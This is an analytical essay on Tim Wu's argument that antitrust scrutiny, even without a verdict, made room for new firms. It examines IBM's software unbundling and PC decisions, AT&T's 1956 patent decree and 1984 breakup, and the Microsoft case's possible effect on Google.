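# Tim Wu's "Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow": antitrust scrutiny and room for new technology firms, from IBM to AI

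## The IBM case and its reputation before 2019

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2019) that an antitrust case can open a market to new firms even if the government never wins it. His example is *United States v. IBM*, which the Justice Department filed in 1969 against the world's largest computer maker and dropped thirteen years later without a verdict. Wu argued that being on trial made IBM's managers cautious, which gave independent software and personal computer firms room to grow.

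The paper first appeared as Columbia Public Law Research Paper 14-623 and then, with minor wording changes, as a chapter in the Cambridge University Press volume *After the Digital Tornado*. Nearly all its evidence concerns IBM. Wu names the AT&T and Microsoft cases as the other two of the late twentieth century's "big three" but does not examine them.

### Monopolization, tying and remedies

American law allows a firm to be a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids firms to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" interstate commerce, as the lawyer Thomas Piraino summarized it in the *New York University Law Review*. Courts take "monopolize" to mean gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out, so a firm that dominates through better products or lower costs does not violate the section. Many suits under Section 2, which lawyers call monopolization cases, are difficult because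 the same act, such as a steep price cut, can look like either exclusion or fair competition.

A firm can shut rivals out by tying, or bundling, which means selling one product only together with another. Antitrust lawyers sometimes reserve "bundling" for packages whose parts are also sold separately, but Wu uses the two words as synonyms. IBM had already lost a case over tying. Before it made computers, it leased tabulating machines, which counted and sorted punched cards, and it required customers to buy the cards from IBM too. The government sued in 1932 and won in the Supreme Court in 1936.

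The win seems to have changed little. The Chicago law professor Randal Picker (2019), in *The Arc of Monopoly*, puts IBM's share of the tabulating market at 88 percent when that suit began and 90 percent by 1952, when the government sued again. Picker argues that tying cards to machines had mostly been a way to charge heavy users more. Ending the tie could bring competition in cards, but it did not make rival machines easier to build, and patents protected the machines. Wu claims that a later case against IBM did open the market, even though the government dropped it.

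The two kinds of antitrust remedy are structural remedies, which break up a firm or make it sell a business, and conduct remedies, which leave the firm whole but restrict what it may do. Between 1955 and 1974 the Justice Department settled about 80 percent of its antitrust complaints before trial, according to congressional reports that Judge Meskill (1982) cited in *In Re International Business Machines Corporation*. Settlements are usually consent decrees, in which the firm accepts binding terms and a judge approves them without ruling on whether the firm broke the law.

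The 1952 suit ended in a decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), that obliged IBM to offer its machines, including computers, for sale as well as on lease. IBM also had to license its patents at reasonable rates and help competitors make punched cards. Thomas Watson Jr., who became chief executive that year, thought the company had come out ahead. The economist Richard Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, explains that Watson expected computers to replace tabulating machines, so the government had won its biggest concessions on a product IBM was ready to leave behind. Despite the patent clause, IBM could also keep much of its technology to itself by making components in-house and not selling them. Langlois thinks enforcers who mean to help small suppliers often push the big firm to do without them.

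### The suit

By the 1960s IBM dominated the market for mainframes, large machines that each served a whole company or agency. The cheapest IBM computer cost over $100,000 and the bigger ones cost millions. Customers paid a single price for hardware, software and service, and could not buy IBM software without the machine. IBM's programmers wrote programs to suit each buyer. The System/360, a modular line that IBM announced in 1964, strengthened its lead.

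Seven smaller firms, nicknamed the seven dwarfs, also sold mainframes: Burroughs, Univac, NCR, Control Data, General Electric, RCA and Honeywell. The government estimated that IBM took about 70 percent of the market's annual revenue. Honeywell, the next largest, had 7.4 percent, according to 1967 press reports that Picker cites. IBM denied having any market power.

The Justice Department had been investigating IBM since January 1967. In December 1968 Control Data, which specialized in very fast computers, sued IBM. On 17 January 1969, the last business day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, Attorney General Ramsey Clark signed the government's complaint. It alleged that IBM's offense began in 1961, as the *New York Times* reported in *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* (1969).

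The tying allegation matters most to Wu's argument. IBM included software in the price of the machine or gave it away, which left independent software sellers with little to charge for. Picker sees a second possible theory in the same complaint, that without an independent software industry, a company good only at hardware also had to write software before it could compete with IBM.

The government also accused IBM of building "fighting machines", models meant to intimidate would-be competitors rather than earn a profit. It further alleged that IBM announced products it had reason to think it could not deliver on time, which can persuade customers to wait instead of buying from someone else. As a remedy, the government asked the court to break IBM up, as earlier prosecutors had done with Standard Oil.

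The case began with six years of discovery, the stage in which each side collects documents and testimony. Control Data had built a huge database of IBM's alleged misdeeds, which government lawyers hoped to use. But in 1973 Control Data settled with IBM and handed over the database, and IBM promptly destroyed it.

The trial opened in 1975 before Judge David Edelstein, who put almost no limit on witnesses. One government witness testified for more than six months, and on some days lawyers read depositions into the record. By Wu's figures, the government's presentation filled 104,000 pages of transcript, while IBM called 856 witnesses and cited 12,280 exhibits. The two sides rested in 1981.

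William Baxter, the Reagan administration's antitrust chief, then reviewed the record. On 8 January 1982 he and IBM's lawyers signed a dismissal that called the case "without merit". Baxter based his decision as much on the government's poor chances of winning as on IBM's innocence. In a memorandum that Meskill quotes, he saw "little prospect of victory or meaningful recovery". He expected to lose on appeal because of a 1979 appeals ruling largely in Kodak's favor, and he doubted that even a finding against IBM would lead to a useful remedy.

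Edelstein did not let go easily. He criticized Baxter in the *Wall Street Journal* and raised the fact that Baxter had once consulted for IBM in a private suit. The Justice Department's own inquiry found nothing that disqualified Baxter, and later in 1982 the appeals court ordered Edelstein to wind the case up. By then, Meskill observed, many of the products in dispute were commercially out of date. (The abstract of Wu's paper dates the litigation to 1984, but the paper's text has the right year, 1982.)

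### The lessons people drew

The suit had a bad reputation before it ended. Robert Bork, the most influential antitrust critic of the period, called it the Antitrust Division's Vietnam. An appellate judge joked that it "went on longer than World War II and probably cost as much". The legal journalist Steven Brill, writing in 1982, described a "farce of such mindboggling proportions" that anyone who looked into it risked sinking along with the lawyers.

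Bork objected to more than the waste. In his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, as Picker recounts, he held that a firm that becomes large through internal growth must be efficient, so breaking it up would leave less efficient firms behind. On that view, a government victory that broke up IBM would have done harm.

Enforcers did become reluctant to bring such cases, though not immediately. Picker counts nine civil Section 2 suits by the Antitrust Division in the 1990s, none from 2000 to 2009, and one from 2010 to 2018. It is hard to say how much of that decline resulted from the IBM case. Wu claims only that the case's failure gave arguments to an existing movement against big cases.

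Wu concedes most of the complaint about how the case was managed. He calls the way the department and the court ran the trial close to indefensible, and he agrees that the government could have had a clearer theory from the start. These concessions do little to weaken his thesis, because the length of the transcript isn't evidence of what IBM's executives did during the case.

Crandall and Jackson (2011), in *Antitrust in High Tech Industries*, pose a stronger challenge to Wu's argument. They examined how the IBM, AT&T and Microsoft cases affected their markets, and they set a demanding test for success in high-technology industries. A case should lead to new products that replace or compete with the dominant firm's, and lower prices alone are not enough. They found it hard to see how a suit that ended in dismissal could have contributed much to the changes in computing. But much of their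 question is about remedies, and the IBM case had none, so looking for a remedy's effects would miss any influence the pending suit had on IBM's decisions. Wu's more specific reply is that they overlooked IBM's decision to sell software separately.

IBM was also cited as evidence for a broader belief that technology brings down every monopoly without help from the law. The argument was roughly that technical change keeps speeding up, so a firm that depends on today's technology will soon be obsolete. Market power in such industries therefore never lasts, and a law against monopolizing them is unnecessary. In this account, IBM fell to Microsoft and the makers of cheaper personal computers, and Microsoft in turn lost ground to Google and Facebook. According to Wu, this belief had become widely accepted by the 2000s.

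In the late 1990s, Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told a conference of antitrust lawyers that many people expected monopoly in high-tech industries to be "self-correcting". He gave IBM as the "often-cited example" of a firm that was dominant when the government sued and had lost its monopoly power in many markets by the time the government gave up. Pitofsky was not persuaded. He said that rapid change often happens at the edges of an industry, while patents and the pull of an established network can protect the firm at its center for a long time.

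The belief still persisted. In 2012, *Antitrust and High-Tech*, a Federalist Society article, cited the recent halving of Facebook's share price as a sign of how fast technology leaders can fall, but Facebook later recovered.

Wu's objection to using IBM this way is simple and, I think most readers would agree, hard to get around.

IBM lost its dominance during and just after its thirteen years as a defendant. Its decline therefore cannot show that technology alone ends a firm's dominance, even if the suit turns out to have had no effect. The timing also limits what Wu can claim, because cheap microprocessors arrived in the same years and nobody can rerun the 1970s without the lawsuit. Wu accepts this and argues that the suit was one of many causes.

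### The policeman

Wu puts "policeman at the elbow" in quotation marks but doesn't name its author. Langlois credits Thurman Arnold, who ran the Antitrust Division under Franklin Roosevelt, but that attribution looks doubtful. The passage Langlois quotes from Arnold is about keeping traffic moving at a busy intersection. In *Antitrust Law Enforcement, Past and Future* (1940), Arnold also wrote of a "traffic policeman on a crowded corner" and compared business without enforcement to a fight without a referee. Neither text mentions an elbow, though Arnold may have used the phrase elsewhere.

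Criminal lawyers certainly used the "policeman at the elbow" as a test of insanity. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *People of MI v Damon Andrew Jackson* (2001), traced the test to a story about an English judge, which a California court had retold in 1897. A witness testified that a prisoner had once killed a cat on an impulse he could not resist. The judge asked whether the prisoner would have killed it with a policeman present. The witness said no, and the judge concluded that the impulse was irresistible only in the absence of a policeman.

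Later courts grew wary of the test. The Michigan judges reasoned that a person who can hold back until the officer leaves may not be able to obey the law in ordinary life. They allowed the test's question as one piece of evidence among others.

Wu's argument depends on how a firm behaves while somebody is watching, a focus that is a weakness in an insanity test. He relies on research into criminal deterrence, which finds that people obey the law more when enforcement is more likely. Arnold had reported something similar in business. When his investigators went into the building trades, he wrote, their presence alone was enough to stop illegal practices. In one city, lumber prices fell 18 percent and sand and gravel prices 22 percent after the inquiry began. Arnold also expected the old abuses to return within a year if the investigators left. His evidence is thin, since he was asking for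 a larger budget and did not rule out other reasons for the price drops.

The builders and suppliers in Arnold's account were also mostly fixing prices, and could stop. A firm on trial for monopolization, by contrast, does not know exactly which conduct is illegal, and any new contract, price cut or acquisition may be used as evidence against it. If the government is seeking a breakup, managers have reason to avoid even lawful moves that might look bad in court. Wu calls this habit "antitrust phobia", a phrase he takes from Joseph Porac's study of IBM. Such caution could leave room for a start-up that IBM would otherwise have bought or crushed, but it could equally stop IBM from cutting a price or improving a product. Langlois argues that antitrust scrutiny has in many cases slowed innovation and sent it in directions that enforcers never intended.

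## What the lawsuit changed at IBM, 1968 to 1986

IBM's managers behaved differently while the government was suing the company. The reporter Paul Carroll, whom Wu quotes at length, described lawyers deciding what people could say at meetings. Nobody could discuss IBM's market share in meaningful terms, and developers could not buy a competitor's machine to see what was in it. Watson wrote that the case "began to color everything we did", though Langlois points out that most of his examples concern vocabulary, such as executives having to give up military metaphors and call a high market share "market leadership".

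Wu admits that such caution could simply have weakened IBM, so he looks for specific decisions that gave other firms an opening and that the case seems to have influenced. He points to IBM's software pricing, the design and contracts of its personal computer, and its failure to buy the firms that computer depended on. The evidence is much stronger for software pricing than for the rest.

### Unbundling

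IBM twice considered selling its software and decided against it before its lawyers stepped in. Burton Grad, who worked on both proposals, describes them in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007). In 1967 one of his managers, Archie McGill, thought IBM could make money from programs it was giving away. A small study found some that customers might pay for, but the objection was that charging for programs might reduce hardware sales. McGill tried again in 1968 with a deeper study, and IBM turned him down again.

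According to Watson's memoir, IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, considered bundling a "glaring violation" of antitrust law and warned that IBM would lose if it had to defend the practice. Grad remembered that Watson was advised of two risks. Customers who received much less help than others for the same price could sue, and competitors could sue over the bundling. Losing to the government would also expose IBM to private claims for triple damages, and Watson's advisers hoped that unbundling first would prevent the government's suit. IBM announced on 6 December 1968 that it would change its software practices, and Watson assigned more than 100 people to work out how.

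This sequence is strong evidence for Wu, because IBM accepted as a legal defense a proposal it had rejected on business grounds. It also makes his claim more specific. The Justice Department had already been investigating IBM for more than a year when the company rejected the second proposal, so the investigation alone had not been enough. The lawyers' prediction that IBM would lose seems to have changed Watson's mind. The lawsuit itself cannot have caused the decision, because the government filed it six weeks after the announcement.

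Wu relies on Watson's memoir and on Grad's published recollections. Hugh Williams, who worked with Grad on the software part of the plan, gave a similar account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985). He said IBM acted "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit" and would have waited another five years if it could, though he added that he could not speak for the corporation. IBM was already collecting for software through the price of the hardware and had no commercial reason to stop. Williams was not repeating Watson's memoir, which came out five years later, but he was interviewed together with Grad, who may have influenced his account.

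The economists Franklin Fisher, James McKie and Richard Mancke argued in 1983 that IBM mainly wanted to reduce the cost of supporting customers. Fisher had been an expert for IBM in the case, and Wu thinks the insiders' accounts have since proved him wrong.

Langlois has a better argument. He accepts that the antitrust threat may have sped up unbundling, but he says it was inevitable and "already in the works". Because the System/360 was modular, other companies could make disk drives and larger subsystems that plugged into it. Customers could then run IBM's software on other companies' equipment, and IBM could not charge for that use while the software had no separate price. Programming was also taking a growing share of IBM's budget as hardware became cheaper. Langlois thinks the real obstacle to selling software was that contracts and intellectual property law did not yet protect it well,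 and that the antitrust threat only made IBM solve that problem faster.

Wu relies mainly on Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer, who wrote that management wanted unbundling "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit". Humphrey also called the 1956 consent decree, from an earlier antitrust case, the "initial trigger". In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, he recalled both a corporate committee on how to price software and lawyers who were very worried about bundling.

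IBM probably had both motives. But "already in the works" is too strong if, as Grad says, IBM had rejected the internal proposals. IBM's choice of what to leave bundled also fits poorly with Langlois's explanation. The operating system, which controls the machine and runs the other programs, was the software a maker of compatible computers needed most, yet IBM kept giving it away until the late 1970s. Grad thought this was a mistake, because a customer could get the system free with one IBM machine and use it on the next five. If IBM's main purpose had been to stop competitors' customers from using its software free, it would presumably have charged for the operating system first.

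### Room for software firms

On 23 June 1969 IBM offered 17 programs for separate lease, starting in January. It cut hardware prices by only 3 percent. Picker doubts that software prices on that scale would have left much room for new sellers. In a *Barron's* article called "Unbundle of Joy", analysts suggested that IBM had created several profitable markets it could easily dominate.

IBM became the largest software supplier, but it did not control the software business as it controlled mainframes. One reason was a rule that every program had to make a profit, which Williams called a legal constraint. The rule kept IBM from using a cheap program to win hardware sales or drive out a rival. IBM's own hardware divisions also hurt the software business by insisting that new programs run only on the newest machines, so each program started with almost no existing customers. By 1974, Grad recalled,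 his division had cut its development staff from 400 or 500 people to about 100, while independent companies were doing well with accounting packages, utilities and databases.

The two men's recollections also allow a rough comparison between software that IBM priced separately and software that it bundled. IMS, its database program, was among the first 17 products it priced, and Cullinane, Software AG and Cincom soon sold successful alternatives. No major firm challenged IBM in mainframe operating systems, which stayed bundled until the late 1970s. This fits Wu's thesis, but while a separate price gave entrants a chance, some products were still too hard to displace. IBM also priced CICS, a program for handling transactions from many terminals, and no competitor made much headway against it. Pricing the operating systems didn't bring in rivals either.

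Showalter and Edelson, in *Captured Innovation*, a study of monopolists that hold back their own inventions, count more than 6,000 independent software companies in the United States by 1980, with packaged software sales above $2.7 billion. Wu says a few firms already sold software in 1968, and Grad names a payroll package from Hankins, a flowcharting program from Applied Data Research and a reporting tool from Informatics. Showalter and Edelson are therefore wrong when they say that, to their knowledge, there were no such companies at the end of that year. They also mention that Applied Data Research received a software patent in 1968, and they list its 1969 suit against IBM in a footnote.

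By 1967 there were enough software products for Lawrence Welke, who worked at an Indianapolis bank, to start a catalog of them. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence A. Welke* (1986), he said that by the summer of 1968 it was "very evident" that IBM would unbundle. This slightly supports Langlois, since the change looked likely to an outsider before Watson decided on it, but Welke did not say whether he expected it because of the market or legal pressure. By 1971 he could count 29 software products with over $1 million in sales, but growth was uneven. A credit squeeze in 1970 cut attendance at his software seminars from 200 or 300 people to about a dozen. Wu agrees that the effects of unbundling took a long time to appear. In 1987, American companies still earned more from programming services ($14.2 billion) than from prepackaged software ($5.9 billion).

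Private companies were also suing IBM. Williams named Control Data's suit and, to a minor extent, suits by small software companies as further reasons for unbundling. Telex, which made equipment that plugged into IBM's computers, won $259.5 million at trial in 1973, but an appeals court reversed the award. Control Data's settlement the same year let it buy IBM's Service Bureau Corporation, which sold data processing to businesses, for $16 million, roughly a quarter of its market value. Wu plausibly argues that the government's suit kept IBM from bundling its software again, but Showalter and Edelson are right to include the private plaintiffs. Even without the government's suit, IBM would have spent much of the 1970s defending its practices in court.

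### The IBM PC

By the late 1970s Apple, Commodore and Tandy were selling computers for individual use, some for less than $2,000. IBM decided in 1980 to join them, and its PC was ready in about a year. The team worked in Boca Raton, Florida, in one of several independent units that IBM had created under chief executive Frank Cary. Wu writes that IBM wanted these units to develop new products and to survive as separate companies if the government succeeded in breaking IBM up.

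IBM normally made nearly everything in its computers. For the PC it used an open design, meaning it assembled the machine largely from parts other companies already sold. Intel made the processor, and Microsoft, then a small start-up, supplied the main operating system. IBM's own divisions produced the keyboard, screen, main circuit board and BIOS. The BIOS, the built-in code that connects the hardware to the operating system, was the only proprietary part.

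The contract with Microsoft had the larger consequences. IBM did not buy the operating system or ask for an exclusive license, so Microsoft could sell the system to anyone. Compaq and other firms worked out what IBM's BIOS did and wrote their own versions without access to its code. With a compatible BIOS and Microsoft's system, they could sell "clones", computers that ran the same programs as IBM's.

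Wu concedes that the antitrust case was not the main reason for the open design. The first head of the project, Bill Lowe, said that anything at IBM took four years and 300 people, and buying parts was the way around that. But Wu argues that speed does not explain the non-exclusive license from Microsoft, because an exclusive contract would have taken no longer to sign. Microsoft was also far too small to dictate terms to IBM.

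Wu takes his account of IBM's motive from a study by Joseph Porac, which gave two main reasons. IBM had had bad experiences developing operating systems and did not want to manage the code. It also had "antitrust phobia", and a contract that plainly favored Microsoft would help it answer any later charge of dominating personal computers. Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris similarly wrote in their book *Computer Wars* that IBM was afraid software writers would sue if it owned the operating system. Both explanations are reasonable, but the passages Wu quotes are interpretations of IBM's motives and include no confirmation from anyone who negotiated the license.

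Langlois thinks IBM gave up control of the operating system because it did not know the system would be valuable. Few people in 1980, especially at IBM, expected a hobbyists' machine to become the center of the computer industry. IBM seems to have badly underestimated the market, since the PC's sales exceeded its forecast by some 500 percent. Humphrey's recollection in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 13* partly counts against this view, because he spoke of great pressure at IBM to have a personal computer by around 1977. But IBM could have wanted a personal computer without realizing that the operating system would be valuable.

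IBM chose the PC's design and made its deal with Microsoft while the trial was still going on, and Baxter did not drop the case until January 1982, after the PC was on sale. These dates contradict Langlois's further claim that the PC appeared just as IBM was "savoring victory" over the antitrust authorities.

Even so, two facts in Wu's paper support Langlois's reading. IBM offered to buy a competing operating system, CP/M, outright, which would be strange if it was afraid of owning one. It also expected its copyright in the BIOS to keep others from making fully compatible machines. If that had worked, Microsoft's freedom to sell the operating system elsewhere would have done IBM little harm, because nobody else could have built a fully compatible PC to run it on. The license therefore makes sense even without antitrust fear, though that fear may have made it easier for IBM to accept.

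Wu also suggests an indirect route, in which unbundling established that customers would buy software separately, and Microsoft and the spreadsheet companies followed that model. He quotes an article in which Grad said much the same about microcomputer software. Yet in the 1985 Computer History Museum interview, Grad said that any influence of unbundling on IBM's development of the PC was remote and not "a cause-effect relationship". Wu's 2019 paper describes the antitrust case's role in the PC as "much more diluted, but not unimportant". In the version he published as a book chapter, "not unimportant" became "no less important", which is a considerably larger claim.

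### The purchases IBM did not make

Wu cites reports that Microsoft offered to sell IBM the operating system, the PC's most valuable component, in 1980, and that Bill Gates offered IBM 10 percent of Microsoft in 1986. IBM declined both times. Wu adds that IBM never tried to buy Seagate or Epson, which made disk drives and printers for the PC, but a computer company hardly needs a special reason not to buy its printer supplier.

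The 1980 refusal came during the trial, so the timing fits the idea that the lawsuit influenced it. But IBM's offer for CP/M again complicates that explanation, because IBM was apparently willing to own an operating system at about the same time.

For 1986 Wu has direct testimony. Carroll reported Lowe as saying that IBM didn't want people to see it as dominating the PC market "too thoroughly". The case had ended four years earlier, but IBM's fear of antitrust action could have outlasted it. The economist Don Waldman, whom Wu also cites, thought the case affected IBM's behavior for twenty years. Managers who had spent their careers clearing decisions with lawyers would not necessarily stop because Baxter had dismissed the case.

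In late 1982, less than a year after the dismissal, IBM paid $250 million for 12 percent of Intel, which made the PC's processor. Langlois says IBM wanted to keep Intel in business. Wu does not mention the purchase. If antitrust phobia stopped IBM from taking 10 percent of another crucial supplier in 1986, it is odd that it did not prevent the Intel purchase, when memories of the trial were fresh.

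The two deals differed. Intel needed the money and also supplied chips for IBM's larger computers, while buying a stake in Microsoft might have looked like an attempt to take over personal computing. But IBM's share of the PC market had been falling since the middle of 1985, and other companies sold more than half of the IBM-compatible machines in 1986. Lowe's worry about dominating that market was out of date, even if it was sincere. It is also unclear how much the refusal helped new firms. A tenth of Microsoft would have been a very profitable investment, but it would not by itself have let IBM stop Microsoft from supplying Compaq.

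### Hastened or caused

Nobody can know what IBM would have done without the antitrust case. Picker finds it hard to separate IBM's legal reasons for unbundling from its commercial ones because the investigation was under way when IBM decided. Wu acknowledges that software might have "become unbundled anyhow" and that the PC might have developed more or less as it did, but he argues that antitrust phobia "hastened the outcome".

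This puts Wu close to Langlois on unbundling, since Langlois also accepts that the antitrust threat may have led IBM to unbundle sooner. They disagree about how much the timing mattered. Wu sometimes writes as if it were decisive, as when he says that unbundling "made possible" Microsoft. If the threat only hastened unbundling, whether Microsoft would have existed without it depends on how long IBM would otherwise have waited.

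Williams's estimate of five years, the only one from inside IBM, would put unbundling at about 1974. It is one man's guess, and IBM might have postponed the change again. That delay would have seriously hurt the companies selling databases and utilities for mainframes in the early 1970s, and some might not have survived. It would have mattered much less to Microsoft, which Gates and Paul Allen founded in 1975.

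## AT&T, Microsoft and the lesson for enforcers

Wu extends his argument from IBM to AT&T and Microsoft in his books *The Master Switch* and *The Curse of Bigness*. In *The Monopoly Question*, an August 2024 essay for the *New York Times*, he offered AT&T as a model for enforcers. A 1956 settlement kept AT&T out of computing and opened its patents to other companies, and a 1984 breakup split it into eight companies. Wu says the settlement gave rise to the firms that developed general-purpose computing and semiconductors in America. He says the breakup turned telecommunications from an "economic backwater" into the internet industries.

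The policeman at the elbow influenced IBM through fear, as managers held back because of what a court might do. Consent decrees and breakups work somewhat differently. A decree binds a firm whether or not its managers are afraid, and a breakup changes who owns the business. AT&T went through a threat, a decree and a breakup, and evidence that one of them let new firms in doesn't show that the others would.

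### AT&T's patents

AT&T headed the Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines, made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Labs. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the subsidiary into three companies. The government alleged that Bell's telephone companies bought only from Western Electric and that Bell refused to license its patents to competitors.

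The settlement of January 1956 kept AT&T intact. The company had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone, license later ones at reasonable royalties, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Wu puts the number of free patents at 7,820, while Langlois gives about 8,600. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) also counted 7,820 in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, using a list that Congress published. Those patents made up 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force.

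The decree's terms were close to what AT&T wanted. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, had lobbied to keep the company together, and the Attorney General had invited AT&T to suggest concessions "with no real injury". AT&T offered to license its patents. A House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

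The decree made Bell's patents free but failed to change who controlled the telephone business. Because 58 percent of the patents had their main use in other industries, Watzinger and colleagues could compare the effect of free patents in a market that Bell controlled with the effect in markets where it did not compete.

They measured innovation by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. A company no longer had to pay for a Bell invention, but it still had to cite it. Because the government's suit might have changed what Bell chose to patent, they used only patents from before 1949. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 patents with other owners from the same year and field that had so far received the same number of citations. They estimated the decree's effect from the gap in citations that later opened between the two groups, assuming that both would otherwise have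 continued to be cited at the same rate.

The two groups kept pace from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, the year after AT&T offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17 percent, with a rise of 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent among large, old companies.

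This is good evidence for Wu's general belief that restraining a dominant firm helps newcomers most. But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so a newcomer could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at 7 percent. The journal version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), again reported a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications.

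Langlois thinks the decree merely formalized what AT&T was already doing. His main example is the transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947. In 1952, 35 firms paid $25,000 each to attend a Bell symposium on it. AT&T bought huge amounts of electrical equipment, so it gained when its suppliers improved on Bell's inventions. Bell Labs was also funded by fees from the telephone companies, so it had little reason to maximize royalties.

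Picker made a similar case in a 2024 conversation with Wu that ProMarket published. He added that military contracts required Bell to share the technology, and that roughly 18 companies were already making transistors by 1955.

Langlois seems to be right about the transistor, and it is hard to credit the 1956 decree with creating the semiconductor industry. But he overstates his case on the other patents. Bell had been charging royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, and small companies evidently used its inventions more once they no longer had to pay or negotiate.

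The lawsuit may have had an effect before the decree. Bell began licensing the transistor in 1951, two years after the government sued. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, calling the 1949 suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. If the suit prompted the licensing, it would be a true case of the policeman at the elbow, and a better one for Wu than the decree. But AT&T's military contracts and its interests as a buyer also favored licensing, so the dates alone cannot show that it was responding to the suit.

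Wu also counts the ban on AT&T's entry into computing as a success. Picker pointed out that it spared IBM a capable competitor, which is awkward for Wu, since the government sued IBM for monopolizing computers thirteen years later. Picker also thinks the ban may have delayed online services, because it helped block a home terminal with electronic Yellow Pages that AT&T had developed by about 1980. How much the country lost is unclear, since AT&T lost billions of dollars on computers once it was allowed to sell them.

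### The 1984 breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing the Bell System of using its local lines to keep out rival equipment makers and long-distance companies. AT&T agreed to a breakup on 8 January 1982, the same day Baxter dropped the IBM case. The local telephone companies became seven independent "Baby Bells", which had to give all long-distance companies equal access to their lines.

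New firms then entered the equipment business, which free access to patents had not opened to competition. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) report that the Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

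Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. They estimate that the breakup raised patenting by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, but the number of its most important patents did not fall.

These figures strongly support a certain kind of breakup, but they are fairly strong evidence against the "policeman at the elbow" argument. By 1982 AT&T had been a defendant for more than seven years, and its telephone companies were still buying nearly everything from Western Electric. The threat of a breakup may have affected IBM, but it did little to loosen the tie between AT&T's telephone companies and Western Electric.

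Langlois calls the breakup "far more an act of deregulation than one of antitrust". Microwave transmission and computer networking had already enabled companies such as MCI and Sprint to challenge AT&T, and AT&T itself wanted to escape the limits of the 1956 decree. The economist Thomas Hazlett (2023), in *U.S. Antitrust Policy in the Age of Amazon*, takes a similar view. He cites Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston, who concluded that the suit mainly overcame barriers that the Federal Communications Commission had put up. He adds that Canada introduced long-distance competition faster than the United States without breaking up Bell Canada.

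The Canadian comparison is a serious objection about long-distance calls, but it is less relevant to equipment, where newcomers needed telephone companies that were free to buy from them. Watzinger and Schnitzer also tested for changes in regulation and think these are unlikely to explain the rise in patents. Still, a breakup that works for a company owning the only line into most homes may not work for other companies. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, apply the lesson only where a firm controls such a facility and competitors are ready to enter.

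### Microsoft and the young Google

By the mid-1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran most personal computers, and the start-up Netscape had 85 percent of the web browser market. Programs could run in a browser on any operating system, so Microsoft feared that browsers would make Windows less important. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, and pressed its customers to make it the default.

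Microsoft was already under a 1995 consent decree. According to Economides, in *United States v. Microsoft*, the decree barred Microsoft from forcing bundles on customers by contract but let it keep adding functions to Windows. Microsoft could therefore treat a browser as one more function. The decree was narrower than Langlois's description of it as an agreement not to bundle software with the operating system.

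In May 1998 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that Microsoft had protected its monopoly with exclusionary contracts and by tying Internet Explorer to Windows (*The Microsoft Litigation's Lessons for United States v. Google*, 2023). The government won at trial, and in 2000 the judge ordered Microsoft split in two. An appeals court unanimously overturned that order, and a new administration settled for less (Axios, *The Microsoft case's long shadow over Google*). The settlement restricted Microsoft's conduct and had three computer experts monitor it for five years.

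None of this saved Netscape, which America Online bought in 1999. Supporters of the case point instead to Google, founded in 1998. Most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser on Microsoft's operating system. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or made Google's site work badly, and supporters believe it would have if the government had not been watching.

Little testimony supports this claim. In the ProMarket conversation, Picker said that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thinks the case changed the company's culture. Bill Gates blames it for Microsoft's failure in mobile phones, an explanation Picker doubted. As Picker reports them, neither man described a plan against Google that lawyers had stopped, which is the kind of evidence the claim needs. The evidence on IBM's personal computer is better, since Picker could cite both Lowe and Paul Allen saying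 that the pending case influenced IBM.

Langlois accepts that Gates thought antitrust affected everything Microsoft did, but he blames the company's structure for its failure to control the internet. A browser that fully used the web would have competed with Windows and Office, so Microsoft gave Internet Explorer to the managers of its older products, who ran it as an accessory to Windows. Langlois also finds it odd that a supposedly timid company bought the phone maker Nokia, but that purchase came more than a decade after the settlement and is weak evidence of Microsoft's attitude to Google in 2001.

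Other evidence suggests that Microsoft did not see what search was worth. In 2000 it ran Keywords, a system for selling advertisements alongside web searches, but shut it down after two months. Pethokoukis (2019), in *Why didn't Microsoft squash Google in the 2000s*, says this was partly because executives feared it would reduce other revenue. Microsoft also stopped working on Internet Explorer seven years before Google's Chrome browser existed, according to Truth on the Market's *Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020). It may have stopped out of legal caution, but it also had less reason to spend money on the browser after beating its only serious rival.

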